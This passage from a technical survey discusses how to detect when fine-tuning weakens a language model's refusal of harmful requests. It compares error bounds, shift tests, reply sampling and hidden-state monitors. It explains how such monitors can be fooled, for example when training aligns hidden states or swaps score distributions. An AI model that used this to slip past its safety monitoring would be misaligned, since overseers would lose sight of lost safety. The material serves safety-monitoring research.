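| Thresholds on 100 fixed scores | 1,798 |
| All linear rules within 10 fixed directions | 52,000 |
| All linear rules in 4,096 dimensions | 29 million |
| Disagreements between pairs of those rules | 61 million |

Measuring drift along one direction does not detect movement in the others, and Result 3 then applies only if the readout is a threshold on the chosen score. Little drift along one direction would be weak evidence that Llama-3.1-8B still refuses, since no single direction restored most of its refusal in Lee and colleagues' patching experiments. The provider must also choose the directions without using the fixed prompts, because choosing them to fit those prompts would invalidate the calculation.

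### Bounds for one classifier

The H-divergence and the HΔH-divergence cover every rule in a class, but a provider usually cares about one classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derived a bound for this case. They compare a classifier *h* with a second rule, *h*′, by

Δ(*h*, *h*′) = Prₜ[*h* ≠ *h*′] − Prₛ[*h* ≠ *h*′].

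If *h*′ is the correct labelling, Δ is exactly the amount by which the error of *h* rises from source to target. Since nobody knows the correct target labels, Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute called a critic. The critic learns to agree with *h* on the source and disagree with it on the target. They then measure the critic's discrepancy on held-out examples and calculate

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + Δ(*h*, critic) + √((*n*ₛ + 4*n*ₜ) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*ₛ*n*ₜ)),

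where *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the sample sizes. With 3,000 held-out examples from each domain, the last term is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The bound assumes that the correct labelling has no larger a discrepancy than the critic. This assumption replaces λ, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

In the running example, this bound is much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and fine-tuning lowers every score by 3. A frozen probe with its threshold at 2 has an error rate of 2.3% before fine-tuning and 42% afterwards. The best critic among threshold rules flags every prompt. It disagrees with the frozen probe on 92% of the new hidden states and 50% of the old ones, so the discrepancy is 0.42. Ignoring the sampling term, the bound is 44%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 77%, including 31 points from λ.

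The assumption fails completely in the earlier example where fine-tuning swaps the score distributions of harmful and benign prompts. Every critic then has a discrepancy of zero, so the bound is 2.3%, but the frozen probe is wrong 98% of the time.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their method on 11 image datasets. A version using the network's internal features always gave a valid bound, meaning one at least as high as the true error, but for ordinarily trained networks it was off by an average of 28 percentage points. A version using only the network's output scores was valid for 98.9% of shifts and was off by an average of 15 points. The best of four earlier estimators was off by an average of about 7 points, but its estimate was a valid bound for only 30% of shifts.

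For networks trained to represent both domains alike, the output-score version was valid only 75% of the time. Such training reduces the critic's discrepancy without necessarily reducing the classifier's error. Penalties that keep a fine-tuned model's hidden states close to their original values could cause the same problem.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by changing how the critic is trained. Where source and target overlap, the original method rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the classifier. *ODD* gives less weight to disagreement on target examples that resemble source examples. It assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier errs no more often on the target than on the source.

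This assumption is doubtful for fine-tuned models. After the fall of 3 in the running example, many harmful prompts have scores between 0 and 2, where mostly benign prompts used to be. The frozen probe is wrong about these harmful prompts, but Mishra and Liu's method would discount them because their hidden states resemble the original ones. The general version of the method restores λ to allow labels to differ between domains, so it needs target labels again. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work.

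Another risk is that a poorly trained critic underestimates the discrepancy, which makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the usual training losses can miss the best critic even with unlimited data. With two classes, these losses are equivalent to the corrected loss the paper proposes, so a probe that classifies prompts as harmful or benign doesn't have this flaw.

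*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes changing how the classifier is trained, so that its disagreement with any candidate rule on the target is at most that rule's source error plus a small allowance. By the triangle inequality, the classifier's target error is then at most λ plus the allowance. This removes other terms from the bound but not λ.

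With all of these methods, the provider does not have to label the target. This is no advantage on a fixed set of prompts that already has labels, but it would be more useful for live traffic. The source could be the labelled prompts and the target users' unlabelled prompts, both run through the same fine-tuned model. Using one model removes the drift between models, although users' prompts might still differ from the labelled ones in ways that violate the assumptions.

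### Tests for harmful shift

A related test raises an alarm instead of estimating an error rate. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call their method Detectron. It assumes covariate shift, so the correct label for each input must not change. The test has four steps:

1. Train a new classifier to agree with the deployed one on the original data and disagree with it on a small unlabelled sample of new data. Agreement takes priority, since disagreeing on the whole new sample earns less than one extra agreement on the original data.
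2. Repeat with up to five classifiers, giving each only the new examples on which nobody has yet disagreed. Record the share on which any of them disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of original data.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new data exceeds the 95th percentile of those 100 results.

If the deployed classifier's behaviour on the new data follows firmly from what it learned, it should be hard to train a second classifier that disagrees with it there without also making mistakes on the original data. With 10 new examples, a test based on this idea detected 97% of shifts between hospitals' tissue images, 37% of shifts between two versions of an image collection and 24% of shifts between hospitals' heart-disease records. With 50 examples, it detected 96%, 83% and 82%, respectively.

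Samples that small are hard to use with linear probes on hidden states. If there are fewer than 4,097 original and new examples combined, a linear rule can usually agree with the frozen probe on every original example and disagree with it on every new one, whether or not anything has shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues saw similar saturation when they trained their classifiers for too long, so they stop early. A provider could also restrict the probe to a few directions. Even then, an alarm would mean only that the frozen probe is unreliable on the new hidden states, not that the model has stopped refusing.

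*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids training new classifiers for each check. They give the deployed classifier a last layer with a probability distribution over its outputs. During calibration, they draw many alternative sets of predictions on held-out data and record the largest disagreement with the classifier's usual answers. After deployment, they repeat the draws on new data and raise an alarm if the largest disagreement is unusually high. The method needs no stored training data, and under certain assumptions it provably tends to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy. Their experiments use images and medical records.

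In work on language models, shift monitoring has mainly been applied to separate safety classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when incoming data no longer resemble the data such a classifier was built for. Fine-tuning is a different problem because it changes the model, while the prompts can stay the same. None of the critic-based studies described here applies its method to a language model before and after fine-tuning.

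### Sampling replies instead

Reading a hidden state takes one pass over the prompt. Sampling five replies of 200 tokens to each of 1,000 prompts requires generating a million tokens, and the provider must then grade the replies. This extra work is modest for someone who has just fine-tuned the model.

Estimating the refusal rate by sampling replies takes no more prompts than the drift measure that needs the fewest. By Hoeffding's inequality, one reply to each of about 740 prompts gives an estimate within five percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The same number of prompts is enough to estimate one score distribution to within 0.05, but estimating the refusal rate directly requires no assumption about the readout.

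The provider can keep sampling as the model changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the running average error above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. For refusal, the error could be the share of harmful prompts the model answers, and the tolerance could be two percentage points. An alarm would then indicate a loss of safety rather than just a change in the model.

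Both approaches can miss rare failures. If a model has lost refusal for one harmful prompt in 1,000, a provider needs 2,995 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Measuring drift is worse for this purpose, because the failure changes the half-divergence by at most 0.001, and measuring even one score distribution that precisely takes 1.8 million prompts. The provider could better use the scores to find the individual prompts whose scores fell most and sample many replies to those.

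Internal measurements have a clearer advantage when a prompt only occasionally produces a harmful reply. If that happens 1% of the time, the provider must sample 299 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. A single forward pass gives the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, so it would reveal a fall from 99.99% to 99%. This measurement uses the model's output probabilities rather than a divergence, and it misses harmful replies that begin with a refusal.

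Grading replies can also mislead. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions also answered the safety prompts with single characters, and LlamaGuard judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Conclusions also changed with the benchmark and with whether the rater looked for refusal or for harm. A provider should therefore count incoherent replies separately and read some of them. A hidden-state monitor needs no rater, but it could fail to detect that the model now answers everything with a single letter.

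### Do hidden states give an earlier warning?

The strongest case for monitoring hidden states would be that it gives a warning before the model's replies become less safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers some relevant evidence. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan measured how far the hidden states moved along directions associated with seven traits, and how often the model declined resources or powers it didn't need.

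The hidden states moved steadily as the harmful share rose. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model refused, compared with training on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

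With reasoning on, the replies showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. A provider who tested only in that mode would have learned of the change much sooner from the hidden states. But the change also showed in the replies when reasoning was turned off, which is a reason to sample replies in both modes. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, hidden states and behaviour changed together.

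Kaplan's evidence about refusal is weaker. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on correct advice and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The test used only 35 requests, and the smallest change it could reliably detect in typical comparisons was 11 to 23 points. Kaplan ran every unchanged model twice to measure how much results varied by chance. A hidden-state monitor needs the same check, since two fine-tuning runs on identical data can produce different hidden states.

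Other work is mixed on whether internal measures give earlier warning than a model's replies. By Kaplan's account, Nghiem and colleagues found that their internal measure detected drift at about the same point in training as the replies became measurably misaligned. Kaplan also describes CANARY, a 2026 tool that checks a model's internal states for signs of harmful training data. Its developer claims that when less than 7.5% of the training data is harmful, the replies show no visible trace of it. If so, CANARY could give an earlier warning of contaminated data, although such data does not necessarily lead to lost refusal.

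Weight changes might also give an early warning. In the single Dolly training run described earlier, Qwen3-8B's weights moved in a harmful direction before most of its decline in safety.

Existing auditing software relies mainly on a model's replies. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, which defines the severity of drift as the fall in average refusal rate across seven benchmarks. It reports refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts separately, so a model cannot improve its score by refusing those. SafeTune can also locate refusal directions and warn when hidden states collapse into too few dimensions, but it uses these tools to diagnose models, not to certify them.

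None of these tools computes an H-divergence, and none of these studies shows that drift on harmful prompts predicts a later fall in refusal. To test whether it does, researchers could save checkpoints throughout many harmful and harmless fine-tuning runs and measure drift and refusal at each checkpoint. They would set an alarm threshold for each measure so that both have the same false-alarm rate on the harmless runs, then record which alarm goes off first on the harmful runs.
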